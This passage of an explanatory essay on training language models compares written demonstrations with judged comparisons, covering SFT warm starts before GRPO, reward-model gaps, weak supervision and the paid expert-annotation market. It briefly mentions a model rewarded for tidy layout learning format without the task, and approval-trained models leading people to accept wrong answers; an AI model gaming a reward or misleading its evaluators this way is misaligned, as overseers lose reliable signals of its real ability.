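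Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, damaged demonstrations much more systematically. They used OLMo-2-1B, an open base model with a billion parameters, and the GSM8K word problems. They identified six kinds of error in the model's failed attempts, such as a wrong operation or a forgotten step. A program then inserted one kind into the correct training solutions and carried its consequences through to the end. The researchers varied the kind of error, its position, the share of solutions affected, and whether the working, the final answer or both were wrong. This made 361 versions of the training data, including the undamaged set. They fine-tuned a model on each and then ran GRPO using the correct answers.

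Some very small sets of three-line examples taught only the layout. In the faulty examples, even the sum was wrong. One gave 26 as the total of 655 and 115.

| Demonstrations before GRPO | After SFT | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 35.00% |
| Full set, all correct | 43.61% | 60.71% |
| Full set, every solution damaged (average) | 13.80% | About 60% |
| Eight short examples with correct sums | – | 60.93% |
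| Eight short examples with wrong sums | – | 69.30% |

A problem counts as solved if either of two attempts is right. Before reinforcement learning with GRPO, models trained on the damaged sets scored up to 43.57 percentage points below the model trained on the correct set, so at least one started GRPO solving almost no problems. After GRPO, even the lowest-scoring of them was only 1.83 points behind.

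That recovery seems to conflict with the film-quotation experiment, where models that started near zero stayed there. OLMo probably recovered because it still had the ability to solve the problems. It had solved 22% of them before any fine-tuning. The kind of damage to the training examples that hurt most, on average, left the working correct and changed only the final answer. A model trained on such examples only has to learn to report the result it just worked out, and a few lucky successes could teach it to do that on every problem.

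The eight-point difference between the two sets of eight examples is probably run-to-run variation, so it isn't good evidence that wrong sums are better than right ones. However, nearly all of the short sets, which had between 8 and 256 examples, beat all 361 versions of the full one. Misra and colleagues suspect that longer training on detailed solutions narrows what the model tries later, which is close to DeepSeek's worry.

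The score without demonstrations may also overstate how much they help, because the test accepted answers only in an exact layout and the model trained without SFT formatted its work badly. With 32 attempts at each problem, that model solved 80.1%, and models trained from the other starting points scored less than 10 points higher. The eight examples seem to have made the model more reliable without greatly increasing the range of problems it could solve.

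Both experiments used small models and simple arithmetic, with a program that could always check the answer correctly. The reliable check is probably the most important of these conditions. Errors in the demonstrations did little harm because the reward later corrected them. When the later check is weaker, it matters more that the demonstrations are correct. For example, if a developer trained a model on eight clauses with a sensible layout but no exception for personal injury, no program would detect the omission. The error would last until a lawyer's comparisons removed it, which they could do only if the model sometimes wrote the exception anyway.

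### Research agents

A model that uses tools has to learn more conventions than one that solves word problems, including how to write search requests in the right syntax, when to stop reading, and how to cite what it found. In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026) trained such an agent from Qwen3-8B to answer open-ended research questions with long, referenced reports. For the cold start, they used 16,000 examples generated by GPT-5, each with reasoning, searches and an answer. They removed examples in the wrong format and, for short factual questions, those with wrong answers.

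Research reports have no answer key, so for reinforcement learning, a language model wrote a rubric, or list of criteria, for each question, and another model scored the reports against it.

| Model | Average over four tests | HealthBench, on medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B with search tools | 31.9 | 5.9 |
| After the cold start | 53.9 | 38.1 |
| After reinforcement learning | 65.6 | 52.8 |

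Shao and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning with a smaller cold start and with none. Scores still improved dramatically without a cold start, so it was not strictly necessary. Qwen3-8B could already search and write some kind of report, which gave the rubrics something to grade from the beginning. But the model trained without a cold start did worse than one first trained on 5% of the examples, or about 800, and the full set gave the best results.

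The cold start also took only 136 GPU hours, compared with 27,000 for the final round of reinforcement learning. That figure excludes the cost of producing the examples, which is modest when GPT-5 writes them but could be very large if researchers had to.

Some agents do get stuck without written solutions to start from. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a search agent whose requests were all malformed. Every attempt failed the format check, so the reward stayed flat. After a short round of SFT on a few hundred well-formed examples, some attempts passed the check, and the agent began to learn with the same reward function.

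### When to write a warm start

Based on this experience, Verma argues that a developer can skip the warm start (also called a cold start) only if the model already produces varied, well-formed attempts at the task, some right and some wrong. If it doesn't, a few hundred to a few thousand good examples are often enough for the warm start.

The test follows from how GRPO works. An attempt earns credit by beating the average of its group, so a group in which every attempt gets the same score teaches nothing. With a simple right-or-wrong reward, if each of G attempts succeeds with probability p, then

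> share of groups that teach something = 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | Useful groups, 8 attempts | Useful groups, 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 7.7% | 14.9% |
| 5% | 33.7% | 56.0% |
| 20% | 83.2% | 97.2% |
| 50% | 99.2% | Over 99.9% |

Training may still work when a model rarely produces the correct answer, if checking each attempt takes almost no effort. R1-Zero made about 5.3 million attempts, so an answer with a one-in-a-thousand chance would still turn up about 5,300 times. The lawyer can't check that many. She would need to look at 500 pairs, on average, to see the correct clause once. At fifteen minutes a pair, that would take 125 hours, compared with two hours to write the clause herself.

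A flat reward can also have causes that demonstrations won't fix. Verma's first attempt at Countdown failed because a 256-token limit cut off every answer. Raising the limit to 1,024 solved most of the problem. In another run, the reward stayed at zero for 156 steps because the task was far too hard for the model. Verma's remedy was to start with easier problems and work up.

However, a run that seems to have stalled may still be learning. Verma nearly stopped a run on hard competition problems because about 70% of its steps earned no reward, but the model was improving on the rest. Counting the groups with mixed results over many prompts is therefore a better check than watching the average reward.

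Whether attempts are well-formed deserves as much attention as whether they vary. OLMo-2-1B already got some problems right and others wrong, yet eight examples with calculation errors nearly doubled its final score. R1-Zero, a far larger model, needed only an instruction and a reward for using the tags. A developer who is unsure whether a model needs examples might as well write a handful if doing so takes little effort.

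Rewarding layout separately from correctness is riskier. Verma warns that a model that earns points for a tidy answer even when it is wrong may perfect the layout without ever learning the task. R1-Zero was trained with such a reward and still learned the task, perhaps because it was already getting enough answers right.

Verma's runs are one practitioner's experience on one or a few GPUs, not a controlled study. The test is consistent with the arithmetic and with most of the experiments above, but DR Tulu shows that a warm start can still help a model that passes it. Qwen3-8B learned a lot without a warm start, but did better with one of 800 examples.

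### Problems the model never solves

These experiments mostly concern tasks that the starting model can sometimes do. Researchers disagree about what reinforcement learning can achieve on tasks it cannot do. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) reports that base models could already produce the reasoning used by models trained from them with verifiable rewards. Six popular training algorithms performed similarly, and the range of problems a model could solve often narrowed during training.

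A model can improve a great deal and still lose some of its range. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a test has 100 problems and that training changes a model's success rates as follows:

| Number of problems | Base model's success rate | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 20% | 90% |
| 20 | 2% | 0% |
| 20 | 0% | 0% |

With one attempt at each problem, the base model solves about 12 on average and the trained model solves 54. With 256 attempts at each, the base model solves about 80 and the trained model solves 60. A user who wants one good answer will much prefer the trained model, although it has lost the ability to solve about 20 problems.

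DeepSeek explains R1-Zero by saying that pretraining had enabled the model to generate plausible solutions, and that reinforcement learning could then pick out and strengthen the good ones. This is close to the claim that training works within the base model's range, although DeepSeek sometimes describes R1-Zero as if training had created new abilities.

By contrast, *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a curriculum, which orders training problems, usually from easy to hard, can take a model beyond the abilities of its base model. This is plausible because a model may become able to solve a problem it currently can't once it has learned to solve an easier version. Partial credit can have a similar effect. In the AIME experiment by Clay and colleagues, rewarding five intermediate results helped enormously, but not after the researchers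 had trained the model's success rate down to zero.

The two sides may disagree less than it seems. A base model might never solve a ten-step problem even though it can sometimes do each step. If training then enables it to solve the problem, someone who counts whole solutions will say the model gained a new ability, while someone who counts steps will say it already had the abilities it needed.

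If reinforcement learning can't teach a model to solve problems its base model can't solve, good solutions to those problems have to come from outside. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* reports that distillation can introduce new reasoning patterns from a teacher model. But if no available model can solve a problem, a person who knows the solution has to write it down, preferably including the checks and dead ends that finished solutions leave out. The written solution also has to be correct, since the model never produces a right answer for a reward to reinforce.

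If a curriculum can extend the range, the expert could write a series of easier problems instead. The lawyer might first ask for a clause that only caps liability, then one that bases the cap on the previous twelve months' fees, and finally one that adds the exception for personal injury. She would need a reliable way to grade each stage. A program that did the grading could save her a great deal of drafting, but if she had to grade every attempt herself, writing the clause would probably be quicker.

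## When is judging answers better than writing them, and when is it worse?

People can often recognize a better answer than they could have written. More than a year before InstructGPT, OpenAI tested how much a model can gain from this, using a task where every prompt already came with a written answer.

### Summaries that beat their references

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained models to summarize Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens. They collected posts that included a short summary by the poster, kept 123,169 after filtering, and fine-tuned base models on those summaries. Then they paid labelers to compare about 65,000 pairs of summaries and used the choices for RLHF.

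Labelers preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on comparisons to the posters' own summaries 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger trained only to imitate the posters, the figure was 43%. When labelers graded summaries from 1 to 7, they gave the top grade to 45% of those from a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on comparisons, compared with 23% of the posters' summaries and 20% of those from a model of the same size trained to imitate the posters.

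Some of this margin came from length, because the models trained on comparisons wrote longer summaries. After the researchers corrected for length, labelers still preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries to the posters' about 65% of the time, roughly five points less than before.

In one post, a man asks for tips for his first ever date, which will be at the beach. His own summary begins "First date after 3 years in a relationship", which could easily make a reader think he had just become single. The model trained on comparisons wrote that he was going on his first ever date, cycling to the beach, and wanted tips on what to do and bring.

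The result shows that judging can make a model better than the writers it learned from, but these writers were easy to beat. They were Reddit users adding a short summary to their own posts. The labelers graded something more demanding, which was how faithfully a summary conveys the post to someone who reads nothing else. Stiennon and colleagues gave the labelers detailed instructions, answered their questions in a chat room and sent them regular feedback. Labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another (73%). The experiment therefore compared careful judging with casual writing. It also relied on written answers, since reinforcement learning started from the model that had been trained to imitate the Reddit users' summaries.

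Preference training doesn't always beat human writers, even at summarizing. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022), evaluators preferred InstructGPT's summaries to human-written ones only 35% of the time. InstructGPT had learned from comparisons on all kinds of requests, so relatively few of them can have been about what makes a good summary. A model fine-tuned on revised summaries, with just 100 pieces of written feedback guiding the revisions, reached 51% (±5 points), while fine-tuning on the unrevised summaries reached 44%. Writing down what is wrong with a summary takes more work than picking the better of two, but less than writing a new one, and on this task the extra sentence or two seems to have helped a lot.

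### Why Meta stopped commissioning answers

*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin et al., 2023) describes how Meta moved partway through a project from having people write answers to having them judge answers. Meta first fine-tuned its base model on public instruction data. It then replaced millions of those examples with several thousand better ones from its own vendors, and the results notably improved. Meta stopped buying demonstrations once it had 27,540.

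Meta checked the quality of its demonstration data by comparing 180 of the human-written answers with answers from the model trained on that data. It was surprised to find that the model's answers were often competitive with the annotators'. Meta therefore put more of its annotation effort into comparisons and eventually collected 1,418,091 of them, about 51 for every demonstration.

The decision makes sense for the kind of answer Meta was buying. Once a model writes about as well as its annotators, another thousand answers from them probably won't teach it much. But Meta checked only 180 examples, and Touvron and colleagues don't report how many of the model's answers were as good as the annotators'. The two demonstrations they print are a rhyme for remembering the first ten chemical elements and a polite refusal to insult the user. A good general writer can produce either, so the check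 has little bearing on contract drafting. Meta also found that different vendors' annotations led to markedly different models, which suggests that better writers might have stayed ahead of the model for longer.

Touvron and colleagues also credit RLHF with making their models write better than the annotators on some tasks. The 180-example check can't support that claim, because its answers came from the SFT model, before any RLHF, and were only competitive with the annotators' own. The summarization experiment is better evidence.

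### When a judge is easier to train than a writer

A reward model can't contain any information about people's preferences that wasn't in the comparisons it learned from. So in theory, a developer should gain nothing by training a reward model and using it to grade new answers, rather than training the language model directly on the comparisons with DPO. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves this for an idealized case in which the two models can represent exactly the same preferences and training always finds the optimum.

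In practice, training a reward model first helps, and Swamy and colleagues tried to explain why. They trained Pythia models, a family of open language models, to summarize Reddit posts. One version learned directly from human comparisons through DPO. For the other, they trained a reward model on the same comparisons, used it to score 25 new summaries of each post, and ran DPO on the highest-scoring summary against the lowest-scoring one. Both versions used the same DPO settings. With GPT-4o as the judge, the second version's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher, whether the researchers used all of the human comparisons or only a fraction.

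They tested several explanations and found problems with most of them. For example, nearly tripling the data by adding more posts made almost no difference, which suggests that the new summaries didn't help simply by giving the model more to train on.

The explanation they favor is a generation-verification gap, meaning that the rule for telling good answers from bad ones is simpler than the rule for producing good ones. In their maze example, judging a route only requires checking that it reaches the goal without passing through a wall, while producing one requires knowing which way to turn at every cell. Simpler rules take fewer examples to learn, so a limited set of comparisons may be enough to train a good judge but not a good writer. The developer can then use computing power, rather than more human data, to search for answers that the judge scores highly.

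Judging summaries doesn't seem to take as large a network as writing them. A reward model much smaller than the language model picked the best of several summaries about as well as one the same size as the language model, and a much larger reward model did no better.

Swamy and colleagues then changed the task in two ways that should close the gap:

| Task | Why judging is no longer simpler | Gain from the reward model |
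|---|---|---|
| Ordinary summaries | – | 10 to 12 points |
| Two-word summaries | There is hardly anything to plan, so choosing the words is as simple as scoring them | About 1 point at best |
| Summaries scored by overlap with a human reference | Predicting the score requires knowing the reference, and a model that knows it can just write it out | None |

The explanation predicts both results. Expert work has many cases like the last one. Suppose the lawyer's clause has to state the annual fee that the client agreed to. Someone comparing two drafts can't tell which is right without knowing the figure, and anyone who knows it can type it in a few seconds. The injury exception is different because checking whether a clause has one is simple and applies to every contract, while drafting one that fits the rest of the agreement takes much more skill.

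These experiments compare two ways of using the same comparisons, both starting from a model already trained on written summaries. They don't measure comparisons against demonstrations. A task that is simple for a network to judge may also be hard for a person to judge, and the price of an expert's hour depends on the person. Swamy and colleagues expect, but didn't test, that the gap will be larger on long tasks that need planning. That would make judging more valuable for the work that takes experts longest to write.

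### What a comparison needs

A comparison teaches a model to give the right answer only if the pair contains it and the judge can tell. Suppose that each answer the model samples is right with probability p and that, when exactly one answer in a pair is right, the judge picks it with probability a. Then

> net votes for right answers, per comparison = 2p(1 − p) · (2a − 1)

The first factor is the chance that a pair contains one right and one wrong answer. The second is the share of those pairs that the judge gets right minus the share that the judge gets wrong. For 1,000 comparisons:

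| Chance that an answer is right | Judge's accuracy | Pairs with one right answer | Right answer wins | Wrong answer wins | Net votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 90% | 420 | 378 | 42 | 336 |
| 30% | 55% | 420 | 231 | 189 | 42 |
| 30% | 40% | 420 | 168 | 252 | −84 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 2 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 1.6 |

Because the two factors multiply, comparisons need both right answers to choose from and a judge who does better than guessing. The third row is the worst case, since there the training pushes the model toward wrong answers. A developer can cancel out judges' random mistakes by buying more comparisons, but if the judges share a misconception, more comparisons teach it to the model more thoroughly. The formula leaves out pairs of two wrong answers, which can still teach the model which fault is worse, as the lawyer's choice between clauses A and B did.

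In 35% of Meta's safety comparisons, both responses were unsafe, so the annotator could only choose the less bad one. In another 18%, the preferred response was safe and the other was not. Both were safe in the remaining 47%.

Meta also asked annotators how much better the chosen response was. When they rated it significantly better, Meta's helpfulness reward model predicted their choice 81% of the time and its safety reward model 94%. When they rated it negligibly better or were unsure, both models were right about 55% of the time, barely better than chance. Annotators also agreed less often on the close pairs. An expert's most valuable judgments may well be about pairs that look close to everyone else, such as two clauses that differ only in whether the fee period is right. A reward model needs many consistent examples to learn such a distinction.

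Training can stall when a model almost never produces the right answer, even if someone has written that answer down. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) examines reinforcement learning in which a model writes out its reasoning and earns a reward based on how probable a reference answer then becomes. One version, VeriFree, uses that probability as the reward, and a model that starts with almost no chance of reaching the reference answer learns nothing from this reward. Another version uses the logarithm of the probability, which adds a term that works like SFT on the reference answer. As with the lawyer's clause C, this term still trains the model strongly toward the answer when the answer is rare.

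### When neither the writers nor the judges are reliable

In the experiments with damaged arithmetic solutions, reinforcement learning repaired nearly all the harm because a program could check every answer. *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt, 2025) examines what happens when both the demonstrations and the later judgments contain mistakes.

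The researchers needed tasks with known answers to measure the damage from poor supervision, so they simulated that supervision with small models. For unreliable demonstrations, they fine-tuned a small model on correct solutions and then collected its answers to new prompts, which were often wrong. For unreliable comparisons, they trained another copy of that model to pick the correct solution over a worse one written by a half-trained version of the model. A larger model then learned from both. The tasks were school mathematics (GSM8K), writing database queries, and following instructions safely. The supervising models had 2 or 7 billion parameters, and the models in training had 7 or 70 billion.

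SFT still helped, and on every task the larger model did better than the small model whose answers it had imitated. Researchers call this weak-to-strong generalization. It presumably happens because the larger model already has much of the ability and the examples mostly show it what to do. But the larger model also copied some of the small model's mistakes, and it did much worse than when it was trained on correct solutions.

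DPO, which should have closed that gap, gave little or no improvement and sometimes made the model worse, mostly because the judge was unreliable. When Ye and colleagues replaced the judge on the mathematics task with one that was always right, DPO improved the model, even after SFT on flawed demonstrations.

They trace the failure to β, which sets the penalty for departing from the reference model. A low β worked best with a reliable judge because the model could move far from its mistakes. With an unreliable judge, a low β also let the model learn the judge's errors, and accuracy fell. A high β prevented that but kept the model close to the flawed SFT model it was supposed to improve on. Training a model on human approval can also make people more likely to approve of wrong answers.

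Ye and colleagues suggest using the comparisons to correct the demonstrations instead. Their method, iterative label refinement, repeats these steps:

1. Split the demonstrations into two halves and fine-tune a separate model on each.
2. Have each model answer the prompts in the half it did not train on, since it would tend to repeat the mistakes in its own half.
3. Ask the judge to compare each new answer with the existing one, and replace the existing answer if it loses. Replace at most 15% of the set per round.
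4. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the base model on the updated set.

If the judge is right more than half the time, the demonstrations should gradually improve. Each round starts from the base model, so the new model can differ greatly from the last one without inheriting its errors. This method did better than DPO in all four combinations of task and model size. The judge's choices mattered, because replacing 15% of the answers each round without asking the judge made the results worse.

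The improvement was modest, however. When a 2-billion-parameter model supervised a 7-billion-parameter one on school mathematics, both methods scored between roughly 35% and 39% in every round. When a 7-billion-parameter model supervised a 70-billion-parameter one, they scored between about 66% and 72%. With a judge that was always right, the corrected demonstrations became about as accurate as a model trained on correct solutions, or more accurate.

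Ye and colleagues then repeated the test with workers under time pressure. They had one or two minutes to write each of 1,000 answers, and 30 seconds to a minute for each comparison. One worker, asked to explain a random forest, a machine-learning method, mistakenly described an unmapped woodland. Another worker later replaced that answer with a model's correct explanation. In each of two rounds, workers preferred the model's answer to the existing one, with at least moderate confidence, for more than 20% of the prompts. Refinement again beat DPO, which improved the model at first and then leveled off.

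These hurried workers seem to have judged fairly well. Ye and colleagues note that the results most resembled their simulations with poor demonstrations and good comparisons, probably because everyday answers are easy to compare even under time pressure. Workers short on time also make different mistakes from workers who don't understand the subject. The study tested only DPO, so training with a separate reward model and fresh samples might have handled the noise better.

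The results favor written answers when judges are weak, because a model trained on flawed answers can avoid repeating some of their mistakes, whereas DPO with a weak judge added almost nothing. A person who can reliably spot a bad liability clause but can't draft one should still judge. If they can't do either, they will do less harm by writing a few plausible clauses than by ranking thousands.

### Where professionals still do better

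Whether a developer should pay an expert to write an answer also depends on whether it would be better than the model's. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested this at OpenAI. Professionals produced real pieces of work, and other professionals compared them with models' versions without knowing which was which.

The full benchmark has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including law, nursing, film editing and mechanical engineering. The task writers averaged 14 years of experience. The work included legal, financial and design documents, often based on reference files. OpenAI ran the blind comparisons on 220 of the tasks, sampling each model three times per task and having three experts grade each sample.

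The best model in that first round, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons. An update to *GDPval* for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, reports several models above 50% and the top one at roughly 74%. *LLM Benchmark Watch* lists 84.9% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but it is an aggregator and so weak evidence for a score. As with LIMA, these figures count ties in the model's favor, so a score of 74% means graders preferred the professional's work in about a quarter of comparisons.

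Newer models aren't always better at this kind of work. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models, runs its own version of the benchmark and ranks models with Elo ratings, the system used in chess. OpenAI's flagship, GPT-6 Astra, scored about 45 points below the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. By the usual Elo formula, Sol would win about 56% of direct comparisons. Astra may have scored lower because it did less work on each task, taking 24 turns to Sol's 45. These ratings compare models with one another, so they don't show how either would do against a professional.

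The professionals' lead varied widely by occupation. Patwardhan and colleagues found that every model had a low win rate in some occupations, while in others several models came close to parity with the professionals. The strongest models came closest in the government, retail and wholesale trade sectors. The comparisons covered only five tasks per occupation, so one unusual task could change an occupation's result considerably, and five legal tasks are too few to establish how well a model drafts liability clauses.

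Task length is a better guide. Models did best on work that takes a professional less than two hours, and their win rates fell steadily as tasks got longer. They also did worse when OpenAI cut the instructions to 42% of their original length and left out details such as where to find the data or how to approach the problem. The benchmark excludes work that depends heavily on unwritten knowledge or on talking to other people, where experts may have their largest advantage.

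Models lost most often because they hadn't followed the instructions fully, although GPT-5 lost mainly on formatting. OpenAI asked other experts to review GPT-5's losses, and they most often judged the work acceptable but weaker than the professional's. They judged it bad or catastrophic in about 29% of ratings, including about 3% where they judged it catastrophic. In another 23%, they judged the model's version better.

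The judges weren't fully reliable either. Two experts judging the same comparison agreed 71% of the time, even though each comparison took them more than an hour on average. Some judges could probably tell which work came from a model, since Claude often wrote in the first person and Grok occasionally mentioned its own name. OpenAI sells models, so it benefits from a test on which they come close to professionals, although it did report that a competitor's model had won.

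### Reviewing first, then writing

Patwardhan and colleagues also compared how long writing and judging take. The professionals reported spending an average of 404 minutes on each of the 220 tasks, and other reviewers checked these times. Reviewing a model's version took an average of 109 minutes, which OpenAI measured with monitoring software. Writing therefore took about 3.7 times as long as judging, less than half the 8:1 ratio assumed earlier for the lawyer, since long documents also take a long time to read.

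These times show when an expert should look at the model's attempt before starting to write. If the review takes R minutes, writing takes H minutes, and the model's version is good enough with probability w, then

> expected expert time when reviewing first = R + (1 − w) · H

Reviewing a model's version first, and redoing the work only if that version isn't good enough, saves an expert time on average when the model's success rate is above the review time divided by the time the work takes from scratch, here 109/404 or 27%. GPT-4o beat the professional's work 12.5% of the time, so reviewing its version first would raise the expert's average time from 404 minutes to about 463. GPT-5 won 39% of the time and would lower the average to about 355 minutes. At a success rate of 74%, counting ties as good enough, the average would be about 214 minutes.

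If the lawyer needs two hours to write the clause and fifteen minutes to judge a draft, the threshold is 12.5%. She should read the model's draft first if the model gets the clause right 30% of the time, but write the clause herself if it succeeds only once in a thousand attempts. The calculation treats a rejected draft as worthless, although reading it may save her some time when she writes her own. It also leaves out the harm from accepting a bad draft, which for a liability clause could far outweigh the time saved.

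### Conditions that favor one or the other

The conditions below can conflict. How often the model produces the right answer should usually come first, because if it never does, the savings from judging can't make up for that. The judge's reliability comes next, because wrong judgments can make the model worse, even if they cost less to collect.

| Condition | Favors judging | Favors writing |
|---|---|---|
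| Rarity of the right answer | It turns up in a fair share of the pairs | It almost never turns up, however many answers the model samples |
| Judge's reliability | Judges usually pick the better answer, and their mistakes are random | Judges are close to guessing or share a misconception |
| Quality of the model's answers | They are often as good as the available writers' answers | The available experts' answers are clearly better, as on many long or loosely specified tasks |
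| Cost | Checking is much quicker than writing | Checking takes nearly as long as writing, or the judge has to know the exact answer anyway |

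## What do experts still write, and what have models taken over?

The professionals in *GDPval* produced finished work for a test. AI developers also pay people like them to produce training data, usually through specialized recruiting companies. This market had grown large by 2026, but published figures rarely separate writing answers from judging them. Developers can also have another model write the answers instead.

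### Who gets hired, and what they earn

Mercor, Surge AI and Scale AI are among the best-known suppliers. Bloomberg Law's *The New White-Collar Gig Economy* (2025) lists bankers, lawyers, engineers and doctors among the people such companies recruit, and Bianet adds programmers and journalists. Axios' *New gig alert* (2025), citing Bloomberg, reports that OpenAI has used former investment bankers to train models for entry-level work on Wall Street.

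The most detailed numbers come from Mercor itself, which publishes more about its business than most vendors do. In late 2025 it said it paid its experts over $1.5 million a day, at an average of more than $85 an hour, as Fast Company Middle East reported. By August 2026 it was paying 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article. The Swedish site Dagens PS, which draws on Fast Company and Mercor's pages, gives an average of $111 an hour.

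These numbers are at least consistent with one another. At $111 an hour, $4 million buys about 36,000 hours of work a day, roughly twice the 2025 amount. That is little more than an hour a day per contractor, so most of them must work part-time or irregularly. A year of such payments would total about $1.5 billion, or 73% of the $2 billion in annualized gross revenue that Dagens PS and Bianet both report for June 2026. Fortune (2025) reports that Mercor passed on roughly 70% of what its first client paid.

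But the figures all come from Mercor, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Dagens PS and Bianet also disagree about Mercor's revenue four months earlier, reporting $1 billion and $760 million respectively. Brendan Foody, Mercor's chief executive, says that demand for experts is three to four times what his company can supply. That may be true, but Mercor is in talks to raise $500 million, so it has an incentive to tell investors that demand is high.

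Dagens PS took the pay ranges below from Mercor's advertisements. The figures for AI trainers in general come from data Mercor compiled from job sites.

| Work | Pay per hour |
|---|---|
| Physicians | $110–250 |
| Finance specialists | $60–180 |
| Lawyers | $60–150 |
| AI trainers in general | $31 on average |
| Simple tasks | $12–25 |

At Mercor's rates, the lawyer would earn $120 to $300 for her two-hour clause and $15 to $38 for a fifteen-minute comparison. Surge AI offers some experts up to $1,000 an hour, according to Slashdot's summary of a Bloomberg report. A higher hourly rate doesn't change the price ratio between writing and comparing, which depends on how long each takes, but it makes a bad split between them more expensive.

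The advertised rates don't guarantee careful work. Bianet describes a communications specialist whose client sharply cut the time allowed for each task. Tasks that ran over went unpaid. The number of workers on her project tripled, and her hours fell from twenty a week to three in her final two weeks. A developer who pays for expertise under these conditions may get answers more like those of the hurried workers in Ye and colleagues' experiment.

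### One task, several products

A former content marketer who uses the pseudonym Katya has described her first project for Mercor. Hundreds of contractors each wrote a prompt that someone might give a chatbot, then the ideal response, then a detailed checklist of the criteria that defined it. Each task took several hours, and other workers reviewed the results. Katya's managers never told her whose model she was training.

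If the lawyer did this task, her prompt would be the instruction to cap the supplier's liability, and her ideal response would be clause C. Her checklist might require a cap based on the previous twelve months' fees, an exception for personal injury, and wording that fits the rest of the contract. Training on clause C would be ordinary SFT. The checklist could also be used to grade clauses she didn't write, including the shorter clause D, which she wouldn't have thought of.

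She would have to decide what a good clause needs before writing either the clause or the checklist. The budget experiments treated demonstrations and judgments as separate purchases, but here much of the same thinking goes into both. A developer might also use clause C only as a reference for grading other answers, and never train a model to imitate it. So even if we know that experts write ideal answers, we don't know how many of those answers become demonstrations.

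Other projects produce further kinds of data:

| Product | Example for the liability clause | Demonstration, judgment or neither |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The instruction to redraft the clause | Neither |
| Ideal answer | Clause C | A demonstration if the model trains on it, otherwise a reference for grading |
| Worked solution | Clause C with the reasoning behind it | A demonstration, with the same qualification |
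| Correction | Clause A with the injury exception inserted | Both |
| Rubric | The checklist | Neither until a person or model grades with it |
| Test or answer key | A program that checks the cap against a table of fees | Neither, but it lets a program do the judging |
| Comparison or grade | A mark showing that B is better than A | A judgment |
| Simulated workplace | Invented contracts, emails and meeting notes | Neither |

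No published figures show how the work at Mercor, Surge AI or Scale AI is divided among these products. Press reports mostly describe evaluation. Fortune mentions tests and rubrics, and Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income* describes contractors who review and critique models' output. Built In cites an offer of $130 to $170 an hour for physicians to review datasets and evaluate answers. This suggests that experts now spend much of their time judging output and setting tasks, but a handful of job descriptions can't show how much.

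The share of expert work that goes into writing answers could have fallen a long way since 2022 while the number of written answers rose. If Mercor's contractors spent a tenth of their 36,000 daily hours writing answers that took two hours each, they would produce 1,800 a day and match Llama 2's 27,540 demonstrations in about fifteen days.

### Mathematics needs new problems

Mathematics shows most clearly how the experts' job has changed, because OpenAI's and Meta's papers describe what they asked people to write. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) reports that contractors wrote about 8,500 school problems and their solutions for OpenAI's GSM8K dataset, first through the freelancing site Upwork and then through Surge AI. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* reports that children aged nine to twelve scored 60% on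 these problems and OpenAI's model scored 55%, which delighted the researchers.

For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), OpenAI paid people to mark solutions that a model had written. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues collected about 800,000 judgments of individual steps, covering 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta moved further away from human-written solutions. Meta asked people for questions that exercised the mathematical skills its models were weak at. Llama 3 wrote the solutions, and Meta kept those with correct final answers.

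A short answer key lets an automatic checker grade any number of attempts at a question, while a written solution shows only one way to reach the answer. R1-Zero, for example, averaged about 25 attempts per training question.

But the questions become less useful for training as the model improves. Once it answers a question correctly 99% of the time, only 15% of groups of 16 attempts contain a mistake, and the model learns nothing from a group without one. The developer then needs harder questions, so the experts' job becomes finding ones the model still gets wrong.

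Some projects therefore pay contractors for "stumpers", prompts on which the model fails. But one failure doesn't show that the model can never succeed. If it solves a problem one time in ten, about 81% of groups of 16 attempts will contain at least one success. Such a problem is excellent for reinforcement learning, even though a contractor who tries it once will usually see the model fail.

Prompts that stump the model also take longer to find as models improve. A contractor with a master's degree in linguistics had been submitting three or four rubrics a week, each for a prompt the model got wrong. By late 2025 he struggled to submit even one a week, because the model kept finding the right papers on whatever obscure theory or language he asked about. His colleagues had the same trouble, and the project ended.

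According to Dagens PS, Bogdan Grechuk, a mathematician at the University of Leicester who helps train models through Surge AI, writes problems that he is convinced no model will solve for two years, then gives them to the latest ChatGPT and gets the answer within half an hour. Dagens PS doesn't report how many problems this has happened with, so the anecdote can't be used to estimate the model's success rate.

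An earlier problem of his lasted longer and gives a better idea of what an expert can add. In an interview that Surge AI published, he described this equation:

> x³ + xy² − y²z + nyz² = 0

The task is to find, for each n from 1 to 6, the smallest positive whole number z for which positive whole numbers x and y satisfy the equation, using zero if no such z exists. The answer is the sum of the six results. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all relied on brute-force searches and got the wrong answer.

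Grechuk then gave GPT-5 an outline of the method:

1. Change the variables so that the equation becomes an elliptic curve, a type of curve whose points follow an addition rule.
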